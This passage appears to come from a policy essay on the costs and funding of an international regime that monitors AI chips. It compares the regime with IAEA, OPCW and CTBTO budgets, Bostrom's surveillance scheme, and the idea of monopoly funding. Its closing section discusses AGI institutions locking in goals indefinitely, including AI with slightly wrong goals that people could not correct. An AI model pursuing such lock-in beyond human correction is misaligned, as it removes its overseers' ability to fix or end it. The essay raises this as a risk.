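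The middle estimate is small by all three measures. The four companies would spend that much in about five days. Rich countries could raise even the amount in the last row if they thought their survival depended on it.

Comparing the regime's cost with AI investment is awkward, though, because the regime would probably reduce that investment. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to build data centres. If investment fell by only a tenth, the drop would be about seven times the middle estimate of the regime's annual cost. Investors would put much of that money to other uses, so it wouldn't all be a loss, but companies might still care more about the ban than about the cost of enforcing it.

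The comparison with world output also does not account for who has to pay. Excluding national intelligence and financial tracking, the middle monitoring budget is about $4.5 billion a year. That is more than the UN's core budget for 2026, which Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse* puts at $3.45 billion. Governments have never given an arms inspectorate anything close to that amount.

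### What is an endless cost worth today?

A cost with no end date can still have a finite value today, because money set aside now earns interest. If the interest rate is r, paying C in t years' time takes C/(1 + r)^t today. Adding this up for every future year gives:

C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + C/(1 + r)³ + … = C/r

A fund of $250 billion earning 2 per cent a year after inflation could pay a bill of $5 billion a year forever without shrinking. The middle estimate of $10.5 billion a year would require a fund of $525 billion, which is less than the four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

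The result depends heavily on the interest rate, and nobody knows what rates will be a century from now. The $5 billion a year would have a present value of $500 billion at 1 per cent and $125 billion at 4 per cent.

If the cost grows by a rate g each year, its value today becomes:

C/(r − g)

With r at 2 per cent and g at 1 per cent, the $5 billion a year is worth $500 billion today. Growth also moves more of the cost into the distant future. The first 50 years account for 63 per cent of the total if the annual cost is constant, but only 39 per cent if it grows by 1 per cent a year. When g equals or exceeds r, each year's payment is worth at least as much today as the one before, so the sum has no limit and no fund would be large enough to cover it.

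Even if governments froze chip production and limited AI research, the $5.8 billion monitoring cost of scope C would grow by about 14 per cent a year for the first three years. If that growth continued, the cost would reach 1 per cent of today's world output in about 40 years. Governments would presumably narrow the search or relax the rules long before then.

Temporary fast growth in the cost is affordable but expensive. Suppose the cost grew by 14 per cent a year for ten years and then stayed at $21.5 billion a year. At 2 per cent interest, all the payments together would be worth about $980 billion today, compared with $290 billion if the cost never grew.

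The regime might also end, as Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to do eventually. If it had a chance h of ending each year, the present value of its cost would be roughly C/(r + h). With h at 3 per cent, the present value of $5 billion a year would be only about $100 billion. But in this formula a collapse saves money just as a safe ending does, so a low figure could simply mean that the regime was likely to fail.

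### How existing monitors get their money

The IAEA's largest contributors have held down its budget since the 1980s. For 2026 and 2027, the IAEA proposed a price adjustment of 3.8 per cent a year to keep its budget in line with prices, but its members kept the budget at its 2025 level in euros. The agency therefore got €51.0 million less than it proposed over the two years, while it was safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material. If prices rose by 3.8 per cent a year for ten years and the budget stayed flat, the agency could buy almost a third less.

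In May 2026 the EU warned the IAEA's budget committee that repeated flat budgets were cuts in real terms and could not continue without affecting the agency's work, but it agreed to support another flat budget for the sake of consensus.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gap. The IAEA planned €159.4 million of operations for 2026 that its regular budget didn't cover. In *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026), John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two of the agency's directors general, and John Carlson warn that such money can give donors too much influence over the agency's work.

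Late payment is a more urgent problem. In another statement from May 2026, the EU said that unpaid contributions to the regular budget were €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members had to pay for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented. In June the EU reported that more than half of the members had not paid their contributions and that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU supports increasing the cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million, which is less than a third of the unpaid sum.

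Tilemann and Carlson mostly blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget and increasingly pay late. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights after two years of arrears. A large contributor can therefore withhold money for many months, forcing the agency to postpone or cancel work.

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, has a similar problem. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget late in 2026 and had used up its €8 million reserve. A weapons expert told Reuters that by October the United States had paid 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution for the year, and the unpaid part would account for about 70 per cent of the shortfall. The agency planned to pause its operations in December, although its inspectors had recently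 found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria.

The United States has reportedly limited funding to key WMD verification agencies, even though the State Department had described two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing American security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). A government may therefore fail to pay on time even for monitoring it believes is useful.

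The CTBTO's record is more encouraging. Its preparatory commission has operated since November 1996 without a treaty in force and has paid for most of a worldwide sensor network. A compute regime might also survive provisionally for decades. But provisional operation excludes on-site inspections, which would be a compute regime's main way of checking what chips do.

Maintaining the network requires a long commitment. Since 2023 the CTBTO has calculated the cost of replacing equipment from its age and expected life, under a strategy it plans to update every six years. In the UN working paper *Sustaining the International Monitoring System* (2025), thirteen states called the network's upkeep critical to the credibility of the moratorium on nuclear tests. By August 2026, funding problems were threatening the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications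 as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

### Would success weaken support?

A regime that prevents disasters gives taxpayers little to see. Years without a disaster are to be expected whether the regime is working or the danger is imaginary, so they can't settle the disagreement over whether the danger is real. They may, however, make the budget look easy to cut.

Nuclear testing offers some support for this worry. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Yet Russia revoked its ratification of the test-ban treaty in 2023, and in late 2025 both Russia and the United States threatened to resume testing.

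The common factor in the present arrears is that a few large contributors, above all the United States, paid late or not at all. The UN as a whole ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues, although more than 150 member states had paid in full. Success is probably not the main cause, because the OPCW ran short of money just as its inspectors were finding weapons, and the IAEA ran short during a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme.

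Support for a compute regime may be harder to maintain than support for the nuclear test ban. A test has almost no commercial value, whereas a more capable AI model could be worth a great deal. With each year of restraint, companies and governments could point to larger forgone gains. Regular exercises in which officials hid chips for inspectors to find could show that the monitors were competent, but not that the forbidden models were dangerous.

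### Yearly contributions or monopoly profits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make a compute regime depend even more on two contributors than the IAEA does, because at first only the United States and China would pay for its regular budget. If they split it equally, either could halve the budget by withholding its contribution. The American half of a $4.5 billion budget would equal only 2 per cent of US intelligence spending, so the main risk would be political rather than financial. A government might well withhold its share just after inspectors had accused it of cheating.

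A treaty body's members would also tend to underfund it. Every country benefits if inspectors prevent a catastrophe, including countries that pay nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay.

A fee on registered chips would weaken both incentives. A yearly fee of about $150 on each of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, or half a per cent of the 2025 price of an H100, would cover the $5.9 billion middle estimate for monitoring. Owners would have to pay it to keep using their chips. But governments would have to collect the fee and pass it on, and the monitor would earn more if it allowed more chips. Governments could instead pay a lump sum into a fund at the start, which would protect the regime from yearly funding disputes as long as its costs grew more slowly than the fund's returns.

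A dominant power that kept advanced AI for itself could pay for monitoring out of the profits from it. Its search for hidden chips might cost $6 billion to $30 billion a year. A yearly return of 10 per cent on the $725 billion that the four American companies planned to invest in 2026 would give it $72.5 billion, more than twice the top of that range. No other country could stop the search by withholding money, though the dominant power's own legislature could.

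A monopoly that funded the monitoring would often have an incentive to spend too much on it. If the monopoly earned $100 billion a year forever, it would be worth $5 trillion at 2 per cent interest. Spending an extra $1 billion in a given year would pay for itself if it reduced that year's chance of losing the monopoly by 0.02 percentage points. The same calculation applies whether the threat is a dangerous project or an ordinary competitor, so the monopoly could expand the monitoring to suppress safe AI that threatened only its profits.

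The same power might neglect dangers that didn't affect its income. It would have little reason to investigate its own laboratories, and might give less attention to a foreign group whose AI threatened only other countries. A treaty body with rival members would be more likely to look for violations by each of them, if it had the money.

### Paying to watch everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most ambitious monitoring proposal that has a cost estimate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considers what would happen if a technology allowed almost anyone to cause mass destruction. In one example, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, people could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning these materials would be nearly impossible, so Bostrom describes a system for monitoring people instead.

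In the surveillance system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who could contact the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's population of roughly 8.2 billion, the total would be about $1.15 trillion, or just under 1 per cent of a world output of $120 trillion.

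The $140 is a condition, not an estimate of what the system would cost. The actual cost would depend heavily on false alarms. If the software flagged each person once a week and an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the system would need about 40 million officers. Paying each of them $14,000 a year, close to the world's average output per person, would use about half the budget, not counting the cost of cameras.

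The main objection to such surveillance is its danger rather than its cost. Bostrom himself warns that it could protect dictators from rebellion and discourage people from expressing unusual views. It could also radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom thinks some technologies would also require strong global governance, but he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure if the wrong group captured it. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom's case, replied that critics often overstate his position. In the reader's view, Bostrom claims that mass surveillance would be necessary only if a technology such as an extremely destructive biological weapon became available. Bostrom also makes the strength of his argument depend on how likely such a discovery is.

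A compute regime at the middle estimate would cost about $1.30 per person per year, roughly a hundredth of Bostrom's figure. It is cheaper because inspectors count chips and visit buildings instead of watching people. But if better algorithms made ordinary computers dangerous, a regime that still tried to prevent all forbidden training would have to monitor homes and offices. Its cost and intrusiveness would then move towards those of Bostrom's system.

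### Could AI keep an institution going?

Advanced AI might remove the need to persuade each new generation to pay. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, could preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change as new staff reinterpret the rules, but an AI institution could keep consulting the same version of its original goals, because software can copy itself exactly and compare the copies to correct errors.

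If such an institution controlled enough of the economy, it could supply its own electricity, chips and inspectors. Its monitoring would still use resources every year, but it would no longer depend on a parliament's vote or a foreign government's contribution.

The argument concerns what would be technically possible, and it requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. An institution with slightly wrong goals would keep them just as reliably, and people might have no way to correct them. Even an institution with the right goals could keep enforcing a limit on AI long after the danger had passed.

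A treaty regime would face a further difficulty, because it would forbid the kind of AI that could sustain it. A dominant power wouldn't have that problem, since it would keep advanced AI for its own use. The regime most able to pay for itself forever would therefore also be the hardest for outsiders to change or end.
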